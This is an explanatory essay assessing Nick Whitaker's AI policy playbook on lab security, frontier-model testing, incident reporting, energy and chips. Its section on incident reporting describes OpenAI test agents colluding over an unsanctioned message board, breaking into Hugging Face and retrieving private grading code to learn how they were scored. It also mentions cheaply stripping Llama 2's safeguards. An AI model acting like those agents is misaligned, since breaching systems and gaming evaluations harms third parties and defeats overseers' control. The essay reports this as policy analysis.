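# Nick Whitaker's "A Playbook for AI Policy": securing AI labs, building energy and chips, and competing with China

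## Nick Whitaker and the argument of the playbook

*A Playbook for AI Policy* is a report on how the United States government should treat artificial intelligence. Nick Whitaker wrote it for whichever administration came next, as a fellow of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, which published it in July 2024. Whitaker wanted Washington to help American AI companies stay ahead of China's. He also wanted it to keep the American companies from damaging national security, whether by letting their secrets leak or by releasing a model more dangerous than they had realised. He admitted that these two aims are in tension, and in much of the playbook he tries to pursue both. Beyond them, he wanted very little regulation.

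Whitaker is a writer and editor by background, and describes himself as "not highly technical". He studied philosophy at Brown University, specialising in logic and language, then held a summer fellowship at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and a technology and security fellowship at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. He is a founder of Works in Progress, a magazine about economic growth and technology that started in 2020 and joined the payments company Stripe in 2022. The Manhattan Institute's *Nick Whitaker* page still lists him as a fellow there and an editor of the magazine, but the editor title looks out of date because the magazine's staff list does not include him. By late 2024 he was also chief operating officer of an AI investment fund in the San Francisco Bay Area.

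The magazine grew out of progress studies, a loose movement of people who study what makes living standards rise. In November 2024 Jakub Kraus, who hosted a podcast for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, asked Whitaker what he had learned from the movement. Whitaker gave two lessons. The first was that AI "could become the single biggest driver of economic growth and progress." Economists usually trace growth in the richest countries to new ideas, which have so far come from people, and an AI that could come up with ideas and put them to use would remove that limit. The second lesson was that people also use new technology in war, so a government that looks only at the benefits will overlook the military dangers. The playbook's deregulation proposals follow from the first lesson, and its security measures follow from the second.

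### From scaling laws to a national lead

Whitaker's argument starts from the forecast that AI models will get stronger as developers make them larger, train them on more text and use more compute, with no new breakthrough needed. (Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in mathematical operations.) He bases this on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between these inputs and a model's performance. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the inputs grow. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by roughly a tenth, over many orders of magnitude.

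Whitaker addresses a gap in that inference in an endnote. The laws cover only how well a model guesses the next word. Getting from better guesses to a model that can write software or plan an experiment takes a second extrapolation, which he calls less certain. He also grants that the trend could break, or that an input, most likely data, could run short. But he finds the record persuasive. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, wrote summaries hardly better than sentences pulled at random from the article. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 scored at the 10th percentile of human test-takers on the bar exam in 2022, and GPT-4 scored at the 90th a year later. Whitaker thought the labs could make another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 within five years. He thought it possible that scaling alone would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people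 across cognitive tasks.

This part of the argument has held up well. On an August podcast from City Journal (2024), the Manhattan Institute's magazine, Whitaker predicted that within one or two years an AI would be able to operate a computer much as a personal assistant does. About ten weeks later Anthropic, one of the three labs he considered the leaders, released a clumsy first version of this capability.

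Developers can predict a new model's average error before they train it, but not what it will be able to do. They find that out afterwards through evaluations, which test a model's abilities, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. GPT-4, for example, turned out to play chess much better than people had anticipated. That surprise was harmless, but Whitaker worries about a similar one in weapons design, where a lab might start selling a model without knowing that it could help a customer build a weapon of mass destruction.

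Whitaker then argues that AI "will likely become the single key military technology" because autonomous systems would let a country field a larger force, and AI could do the planning work of top generals and speed up the invention of further weapons. As evidence he cites at least 800 unclassified AI projects at the Pentagon, an American programme called Replicator that aimed to build thousands of autonomous weapons within two years, and China's investment in military AI. These examples show that armed forces take AI seriously, but not that it will outrank every other military technology. That claim rests more on the forecast of continued progress than on anything armies had done by 2024.

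But if the forecast is right, Whitaker argues, the United States must lead, because "there is no responsible approach to AI that allows our adversaries to win." It must also watch its own companies, because they could lose the lead through poor security or create new dangers by accident.

Kraus asked Whitaker what a lead is for, and whether the race would be over if America built AGI first. Whitaker said he wasn't sure. He argued that a lead would let the United States set the terms on which the world uses the technology, and would give it time to work on controlling AI instead of skipping that work to race China. Kraus objected that a lead may not last, because computing gets cheaper every year, developers keep finding ways to train strong models for less, and an algorithm can spread by word of mouth. Whitaker conceded part of this, then went well beyond anything in the playbook, suggesting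 that the leading country could use its AI to find back doors in foreign data centres and disable the centres, stopping dangerous projects without killing anyone.

His case for racing depends heavily on that answer, which is thin. Whitaker likens the idea to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet set Iran's programme back but didn't end it, and Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A government that learned of a plan to switch off its most important military project might well act before the plan was ready. Without some such way to keep the lead, Whitaker is left with the more modest claim that being ahead gives a country more time. That claim is easier to believe, and it is enough to support most of the playbook's proposals.

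Whitaker described his position to City Journal as a "third way" between the AI safety community and the effective accelerationists, who want faster development. In his view, the safety community saw early that AI would matter but then fixated on people losing control of it. The accelerationists, he thinks, underestimate AI by expecting it to be about as important as the internet. He faults both camps for neglecting foreign policy. That charge is too sweeping for the safety community, since Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of an AI arms race in 2013. But his third way explains why the playbook calls for both looser environmental review and government-funded research on controlling advanced AI.

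### Which systems to leave alone

By April 2024, American lawmakers had introduced more than 680 bills on AI, and Whitaker thought many were misplaced or overly broad. He proposes sorting AI systems before regulating any of them.

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as detecting breast cancer, translating or playing chess. Whitaker regards it as ordinary software that has become more capable, and would leave most of it alone. Where a narrow system gives medical, legal or financial advice, the existing rules for those professions can cover it. Broadly capable AI differs in what it learns from. He explained on the City Journal podcast that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained only to win games. A large language model trains to predict text, and because people write about nearly everything, a model that predicts text well also learns about cooking, programming and chemistry.

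Two classes of system need scrutiny on this scheme:

- narrow systems that someone has built for military or intelligence work, or that someone could turn into weapons;
- advanced general-purpose models, which may contain dangerous abilities whether or not their makers intended them.

Whitaker has a workable test for the second class. He would keep the compute threshold that President Biden set in a 2023 executive order, an amount of training compute above which a model falls under extra rules. Only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would cross it, so it wouldn't affect a small company fine-tuning a chatbot.

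The first class is much harder to define because "could turn into weapons" covers a great deal. Whitaker lists protein folding among the narrow uses of AI, and Kraus raised biological design tools as a possible route to more precisely targeted bioweapons. Whitaker also gives facial recognition as an example of narrow AI, and two paragraphs later he names it as a tool of political oppression. Since narrow systems can also be dangerous, what matters is how much harm a system could do, and Whitaker offers no way to measure that for narrow systems. Biden's order did include a measure for one kind, setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Whitaker endorses the order's general threshold but does not discuss the biological one.

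### Four principles, with some powers held in reserve

Whitaker groups his proposals under four principles.

1. **Keep and extend the American lead.** This covers security at the labs, visas for foreign researchers, energy, data centres and chip factories, and limits on what reaches hostile countries.
2. **Protect against AI-powered threats.** The government would see that the strongest models go through testing, guard supplies that a weapon-maker would need, such as made-to-order DNA, and require companies to report serious incidents.
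3. **Build state capacity.** Federal agencies need enough money and expertise to understand AI and to use it themselves.
4. **Protect human integrity and dignity.** Here Whitaker deals with jobs, sexual deepfakes and political advertising.

The other principles depend on the third, because an agency without specialists cannot judge a test result. In February 2024 the government had authorised agencies to hire AI experts at salaries from about $51,000 to $160,000. Whitaker compared this with an average of $200,000 for an AI engineer in private industry, and proposed a special federal rate at least 30 percent above the existing scale. A 30 percent increase would raise the top salary to about $208,000, so only the most senior public posts would match an average private one. He told Kraus that higher pay was necessary but "demonstrably insufficient", and that he liked fellowships that guide scientists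 through the government's opaque hiring process. He also wanted at least $100 million for a shared national computing resource for university researchers who could not afford frontier work, growing into a $1 billion programme within two years if the pilot succeeded.

The first principle refers throughout to two assets, model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished training methods that let a lab build a stronger model with the same compute. Whitaker thinks the secrets matter more, because a thief could use them to train better models instead of having only the one that was stolen.

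His main legal tool for protecting both is export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls for items with both civilian and military uses. Whitaker wants Congress to give BIS clear authority over AI models as well as chips. That authority could cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and which he calls open source. But he told City Journal that BIS should not use such a power yet, and that he was "highly opposed" to the efforts then under way to ban open-source models. He wanted the authority in place before a model could give real help with a biological or nuclear weapon, because he expected the government to be slow to notice.

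Much of the playbook follows the same pattern of acquiring the power early and using it late, and Whitaker's answer to readers who doubt the forecast depends on it. If AI advances more slowly than he expects, he writes, his measures "will do little to unnecessarily hamper the industry." He is right about many of them. Cheap electricity is worth having anyway, screening DNA orders guards against terrorists with or without AI, and the compute threshold can rise if the models above it prove harmless. He told Kraus that security rules should also track capabilities, and that laxer ones would be reasonable if progress stalled. His claim is less true of the cybersecurity standards he wants for the next generation of models, which cost money from the first day.

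The hedge is also one-sided. It protects the industry if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, a power held in reserve helps only if officials recognise when to use it. Whitaker himself doubts that they will be quick.

### Jobs, deepfakes and political advertising

The fourth principle takes up about a page, and Whitaker presents it as an exception to his general reluctance to regulate.

Whitaker proposes only that the government measure AI's effects on employment, and he considers anything stronger premature. AI might be like the computer, which helped most workers and replaced some, or it might replace human labour across much of the economy. He notes that forecasters have a poor record on the details. Few would have guessed that illustration and voice acting would be among the first jobs to go. He therefore wants the White House to commission a yearly report from the Council of Economic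 Advisers, the president's in-house economists, on AI's current and likely future effects on jobs.

The playbook doesn't cover AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. When Kraus asked about them, Whitaker took the same position. He would let people find out for themselves which uses are good for them, and let states take different approaches. But he said preventive measures would make sense if society were heading for a point where everyone was addicted to companions and nobody talked to anyone else.

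Whitaker suggests a ban only for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake pornographic images of real people made without their consent. He argues that these images have little value and can do their subjects serious psychological and reputational damage, and that many states already outlaw "revenge porn", which is nearly the same thing. Both Republican and Democratic states were considering bans on making the images, and he urged the federal government to consider one too.

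Congress has since passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, real or computer-made, without that person's consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The Act is narrower than the state proposals Whitaker cited because it punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making one. It goes further than Whitaker did in requiring platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty that began in May 2026.

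Whitaker wants candidates and political action committees to disclose when they use AI in political advertising, and the Federal Election Commission to reprimand those who don't. He thinks a ban would cover too much, since campaigns may soon use AI in most video editing. He also enjoys deepfakes that everyone recognises as fake, which he told City Journal had produced "a lot of great memes". In September 2024, however, the Commission declined to write new rules for AI and announced that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban forbids certain kinds of deception but doesn't require campaigns to label their use of AI. A labelling rule also wouldn't stop foreign governments or anonymous hoaxers, who can strip out watermarks and don't care about American law. Whitaker told City Journal that he saw no good solution to that problem and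 expected people to learn to trust video and audio less.

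## What the playbook asks of AI labs: security, testing and incident reports

Whitaker puts security ahead of everything else he asks of AI companies. In 2024, he thought American labs were highly vulnerable to hackers and spies, and that guarding their secrets would hold rivals back more than export controls on advanced chips. He writes that better chips give a developer marginal advantages, while a thief who took two years of algorithmic improvements could easily build models an order of magnitude better at no extra cost.

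### What a thief would gain

The figure behind this claim comes from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's study of progress on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. Whitaker mistakenly calls ImageNet an AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given score every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about 6.3, in two years, and a tenfold reduction would take two and a half years.

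Most estimates for language models are at least as high. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers 231 models; Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of how fast AI gets more efficient at a fixed task. The highest figure is the author's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that also tries to count gains from the later stages of training. Here is what each rate comes to over two years:

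| Basis of the estimate | Rate | Compute saving over two years (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, cited by Whitaker | halves every 9 months | 6.3 times (1.9 to 64) |
| 231 language models, Epoch AI | halves every 8 months | 8 times (3.3 to 28) |
| Four pooled estimates, Tadepalli | 2.5 times a year | 6.3 times (2.3 to 57) |
| Newsletter author's best guess, Epoch AI | 10 times a year | 100 times (4 to 2,500) |

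So "order of magnitude" was a fair guess, though the ranges are very wide. The comparison with chips is much weaker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or 25-fold over two years. This exceeds three of the four central estimates in the table, so it is hardly marginal. Some of the growth came from buying more chips rather than better ones, but export controls limit both.

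A thief would also need chips to benefit from the secrets. Epoch AI's post describes experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny by frontier standards, so the advantage may not keep growing at full scale. If it does, a country short of compute would gain less from a stolen method than the lab that invented it.

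Another problem with using any of these rates is that they measure the progress of the whole field, much of which is public. Google researchers, for example, published the transformer in 2017. A spy can take only the part of a lab's lead that rivals haven't already read about or worked out for themselves. Epoch AI's author also suspects that better training data accounts for much of the measured progress, and a thief would have to copy that data as well as the recipe.

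### Secrets or weights?

Whitaker ranks algorithmic secrets above model weights, and complains in an endnote that most discussion of lab security concerns the weights.

The playbook understates what a thief could do with stolen model weights. Elsewhere it cites researchers who stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A thief could do the same to a stolen model, or train it further for military work. By November 2024 Whitaker's emphasis had changed. He said on the Center for AI Policy podcast that a spy who reached a lab's weights could "literally steal an entire AI system", and that securing the labs was the top priority for the next year. He worried about North Korea and rogue hacker groups as well as China.

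Each position makes sense for a different thief. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one, so North Korea would get more from the weights. China has the large data centres and capable researchers needed to use the training methods. The two assets need different defences. The weights of a frontier model fill a very large file, so a lab can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its servers. Anthropic described such a limit in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025). The limit doesn't protect a training method that an employee can remember and tell someone else.

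### The Ding case

Whitaker cites the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer arrested in March 2024, to show that the danger "is not theoretical." According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

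A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to a year in prison less one day, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

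The case supports Whitaker's general point, since an employee of Google, one of the world's most sophisticated technology companies, spent about a year taking its secrets. It fits the rest of his argument less well, because Ding took details of Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, rather than model weights or training algorithms. Chip controls exist to deny China this kind of technology. Ding was also an insider, while Whitaker thinks hacking is probably the greater risk because few employees can access a lab's most important secrets.

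It is also unclear whether Whitaker's remedy would have stopped Ding. Whitaker told the Center for AI Policy podcast that lab employees shouldn't be able to take jobs with enterprises affiliated with a hostile state. But Chhabria found no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

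### Export rules as a security standard

Whitaker wants to protect lab secrets through export law, and the United States has two systems to choose from. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover technology made for military use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" technology that has both civilian and military uses.

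ITAR is the stricter of the two. Whitaker says it requires everyone who works with the controlled technology to be a "US person" (broadly, a citizen or permanent resident) and requires companies to get approval before sending technical data abroad. He rejects ITAR for AI because labs depend on foreign researchers and do little business with the military. He adds that it doesn't focus on cybersecurity.

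That last reason doesn't favour the EAR, which set no general cybersecurity standard for companies either, so Whitaker has to add one. The EAR could also cause staffing problems, because they treat sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A lab might need a licence to let a foreign researcher on its staff read its code. Whitaker says the new rules must take account of the industry's need for foreign talent, but he doesn't explain how.

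Whitaker would add Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST wrote it for contractors, universities and others that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The third revision, which he cites, has 97 requirements. They cover such things as who may log in, how users prove their identity, what records the system keeps, how an organisation screens its staff and what it does after a breach.

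This is a minimum, and a fairly low one for Whitaker's purpose, which is to make sure state-sponsored hackers can't easily get at lab secrets. NIST has a separate supplement, SP 800-172, with tougher requirements for information that such hackers are likely to go after. But Whitaker allows for rules "more stringent than" the basic standard, and on the Center for AI Policy podcast he described tightening security in stages. The next generation of models would get SP 800-171. Later ones would get the protection that contractors give to advanced weapons or nuclear submarines, then something like the Manhattan Project's security, and finally something better still, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. He said cybersecurity experts had persuaded him that demanding the strictest measures at the outset was neither feasible nor desirable.

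Raising security only as models improve leaves a lab's newest secrets exposed, because the lab discovers the methods for its next model while its security is still matched to the current one. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this argument in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series that the playbook cites on lab security.

RAND offers a more precise ladder. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop:

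- level 1: amateurs;
- level 2: professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt;
- level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders;
- level 4: the standard operations of the most capable states;
- level 5: those states' top-priority operations.

Whitaker said on the podcast that he believed Google DeepMind had rated itself below level 2 on RAND's criteria. He was probably misremembering a passage in *Situational Awareness*, where Aschenbrenner wrote that DeepMind admitted to being at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Whitaker's remark is therefore poor evidence of where DeepMind stood on RAND's criteria.

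Labs have since moved in the direction Whitaker wanted. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework ties its recommended protections to RAND's security levels and recommends stronger ones as models gain dangerous abilities. Anthropic tightened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and said the new measures should stop most criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers, who are the focus of Whitaker's argument.

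### Testing the largest models

Labs already tested their own models in 2024, often with help from outside groups such as METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Whitaker would make testing compulsory for any model above Biden's compute threshold, which was 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its line ten times lower. Both the lab and the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, would evaluate each model above the threshold. They would look for five abilities:

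- greatly increasing the harm that hostile actors can do;
- surviving and spreading on its own;
- superhuman persuasion;
- helping to create weapons of mass destruction;
- giving significant help to military operations.

Under the playbook, a model that turned out to be a significant military asset would be subject to export controls. Whitaker also wants evaluators to find out how a model behaves after someone has removed its safeguards or found a prompt that gets around them. This is sensible, because evaluators can learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for a determined user.

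A rule proposed by BIS would have required owners to report computing clusters that can perform 10^20 operations a second. At top speed, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of top speed, and at 40 percent of it, the run would take 29 days.

Compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is a crude measure of danger and becomes cruder over time. If software improves tenfold a year, a guess published by Epoch AI, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in two years. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models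 now also gain ability from extra computing after training, which a training threshold doesn't count.

Whitaker asks for regular review of the testing threshold, but mainly so that it can rise. He doesn't propose lowering it when smaller models acquire abilities that once required a frontier model. That case matters more for security policy, because small models are the ones criminals and poor states can afford to train. The threshold still identifies the newest frontier models, where surprises are most likely, but it can't be the only trigger for a test.

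Federal policy soon moved away from the scheme. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished its reporting rule. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models under voluntary agreements. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before their release, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026). Whitaker had proposed compulsory evaluations. At the state level, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model by the same threshold Whitaker used, 10^26 operations.

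### Paying for the tests

Whitaker thought the government was spending far too little on the staff needed for compulsory testing. He gives NIST's 2024 funding as about $35 million, which must mean its AI work alone, since the agency's whole budget is over $1 billion. Biden's 2025 budget asked for $65 million for AI programmes across the Commerce Department, including the institute. Whitaker wanted funding to match that of the British AI Safety Institute, which he puts at £100 million a year, then about $127 million. He also proposed higher federal pay for AI specialists, which would help the government hire testers.

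He also wanted the government to fund research that companies neglect because its benefits spread across the whole industry. He listed better evaluations, better cybersecurity, interpretability and scalable oversight. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, and it might one day let a developer detect when a chatbot is giving an answer it has stored as false. Scalable oversight concerns how people supervise models. Developers currently train models partly by having people grade their answers, which stops working when the answers become too complicated for people to judge. Researchers are looking for ways around this, such as having one AI help people check another. This research matters to the testing plan because evaluating what a model can do doesn't show whether its developer can control it.

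Whitaker asks less of the labs' own safety plans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a policy on what they would do if a new model proved dangerous. Whitaker agrees with critics that these policies left out basic elements of risk management, such as how much risk the company would tolerate. He wants the institute to write a common standard. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow such a policy, but lets them decide most of its content.

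### Reporting incidents

The playbook models incident reporting on a 2022 cybersecurity law that requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to report serious hacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. In July 2024, CISA had only proposed the rule that would bring this requirement into force, though Whitaker writes as if it already applied.

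He would count three things as AI incidents: "the possibility or actuality of an AI doing major harm", an AI acting autonomously in unintended ways, and an AI deceiving users. Frontier models and sensitive uses, such as policing, would face stricter requirements. He rightly concedes that the definition needs work. He cites an Air Canada chatbot that offered a customer a refund the airline hadn't intended. He calls such cases largely frivolous, but this one arguably meets his definition, as would many ordinary mistakes. The "possibility" of major harm could cover every frontier model. An agency that received all these reports would struggle to find the important ones.

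SB 53 has the opposite problem. Since January 2026 it has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days. The term covers death or injury from stolen weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million the 72-hour reporting deadline Whitaker proposed, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

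An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is hard to classify under either definition. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

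Whitaker's definition easily covers this incident, because the agents acted autonomously in ways their developer hadn't intended. California's fits badly, because a break-in at a software company is unlikely to injure anyone or do $1 billion of damage. Its clause on deception might apply, but lawyers could argue either side because the agents were in a test, though it tested hacking rather than deception. Whitaker's wording is vague, but it covers a serious warning that California's more careful law may miss. A better rule would keep his clause on unintended autonomous action and limit it to cases where a model gets past a security barrier or enters a system without permission.

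Another flaw in the 72-hour model is that AI developers would be reporting on themselves, and they would have lawsuits and lost customers to fear. The cybersecurity law has the victim of a hack report it, but a victim might not know that the intruder was an AI. A reporting duty therefore needs an outside check, such as protection for employees who speak up, which SB 53 provides and the playbook does not mention.

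The break-in also shows a gap between Whitaker's security rules and his testing rules. He treats evaluations as the main way to discover a dangerous ability before it does harm, but in this case the harm came from the evaluation. His security measures are meant to keep foreign spies and hackers out of the labs, but a security standard now also has to protect labs from their own models. On 19 July, by OpenAI's account, five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

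## Staying ahead of China: energy, chips, talent and export controls

Better security would stop American labs from losing their lead to thieves. To widen that lead, Whitaker wants the labs to have more electricity, chips and researchers than their Chinese rivals, and export controls to hold those rivals back. His case for more electricity depends on a forecast that can now be checked against two years of building.

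### The power forecast

Whitaker estimates that training a leading model took about 10 MW of constant power in 2022, enough for roughly 10,000 homes, and 100 MW in 2024, enough for roughly 100,000. He projects that the power needed will keep rising tenfold every two years to 2030. These figures come from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.

The forecast of 1 GW for 2026 was very close. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW in November. Colossus 2 in Memphis is next at 946 MW, followed by OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Another Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would make it the largest, but the record is around 1 GW either way. Labs also use these sites to run experiments and serve customers, so a single training run may draw less power.

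The later forecasts look too high. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is a 5.3-fold rise in two years, not a tenfold one. If the trend continues from New Carlisle, the gap grows quickly:

| Year | Playbook's forecast for one model | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW | about 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 5.5 GW on trend |
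| 2030 | 100 GW | 29 GW on trend |

Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown nearly 11-fold in two years. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the labs got their tenfold growth in computing from about a fivefold growth in power. The smaller growth in power therefore doesn't mean that AI is growing more slowly than Whitaker expected.

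Whitaker writes that 100 GW would be 25 percent of current US "energy production". He must mean electricity, because 100 GW is only a few percent of total energy production, which includes fuel for vehicles and heating. Even for electricity, 25 percent is somewhat high. Edwards (2026), in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, reports a Harvard-led estimate that 403 very large US data centres used 82 terawatt-hours in the year to April 2025, about 1.8 percent of national consumption. National consumption therefore averaged about 520 GW, and 100 GW would be 19 percent of it. Whitaker's forecast is also steep, since he expected a single model in 2028 to need more power than the 9.4 GW that all 403 data centres together averaged.

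### Gas, permits and neighbours

Whitaker would meet the demand for energy with every available source, including solar, wind, nuclear and natural gas. He prioritizes sources that companies can deploy quickly, and singles out shale deposits such as the Marcellus formation in Pennsylvania. He would keep fracking legal and exempt energy projects from "onerous environmental reviews" where possible.

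Whitaker's evidence is that US petroleum production grew by 7.9 percent a year between 2009 and 2019, a figure from a Reuters column about shale oil. Gas production would be the right statistic, because the Marcellus is a gas field and gas supplies about 40 percent of American electricity, while oil supplies less than 1 percent. Gas output grew by about 5 percent a year over the same decade.

The slower rate would still provide enough fuel. Efficient gas plants producing 100 GW around the clock would burn about 6 trillion cubic feet a year, which is roughly a sixth of US production in 2023, or about three years of growth at the old rate.

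But a data centre also needs turbines, and either a grid connection or a way to get power without one. The playbook cites a data centre that Amazon bought for $650 million beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In November 2024, federal energy regulators rejected a plan to raise the power it drew directly from the plant from 300 to 480 MW. Other developers generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* covers seven planned OpenAI sites with a combined capacity of more than 9 GW, and at least three of them use on-site gas plants.

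Whitaker was right to expect the industry to turn to gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), from a group that campaigns on the industry's pollution, counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, though developers may never build much of it. The playbook doesn't discuss the harm to the climate. The 403 data centres in the Harvard-led study accounted for 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year, and Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's computing alone could account for 32 million tonnes in 2028. In the Center for AI Policy's *Nick Whitaker on AI Policy Principles* (November 2024), Whitaker called for more energy in allied countries too, "even coal and gas", and complained that Europe's climate commitments were holding back its data centres.

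Federal policy has moved towards Whitaker's position. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres, partly by exempting more of them from detailed environmental review. As the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, points out, the order also told the commerce secretary to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

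Opposition to data centres is mostly local, and federal permits do little to reduce it. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). Pew found that the share who thought data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent that summer. In July, New York's governor issued an order restricting very large data centres. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, are fighting in court to stop a 500 MW project in the state near Tonawanda Seneca land.

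Most of the building still continues. The site's map shows 76 large AI data centres in operation, 20 under construction and eight that opponents have contested or stopped, though its editors compile the last group by hand and may miss some. Whitaker treats permits as a problem of federal rules, but some developers need to win a zoning vote from a county board. The promise of cheaper power for the AI industry is unlikely to persuade residents who expect higher bills.

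### Chip factories

The CHIPS Act of 2022 pays companies to make chips in the United States because most advanced production is in Taiwan. Factories that receive federal money fall under the National Environmental Policy Act, and Whitaker warned that the required review could delay construction by two years or more. He wanted Congress to exempt these projects. Within three months of the playbook's publication, President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted many subsidised factories.

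Whitaker also wanted Congress to delete three diversity provisions that he said were slowing down the chip factories. One of them creates a chief diversity officer at the National Science Foundation. Deleting it would not have sped up any factories, because the foundation funds research and doesn't build them. In January 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programmes, which greatly weakened such provisions without action by Congress.

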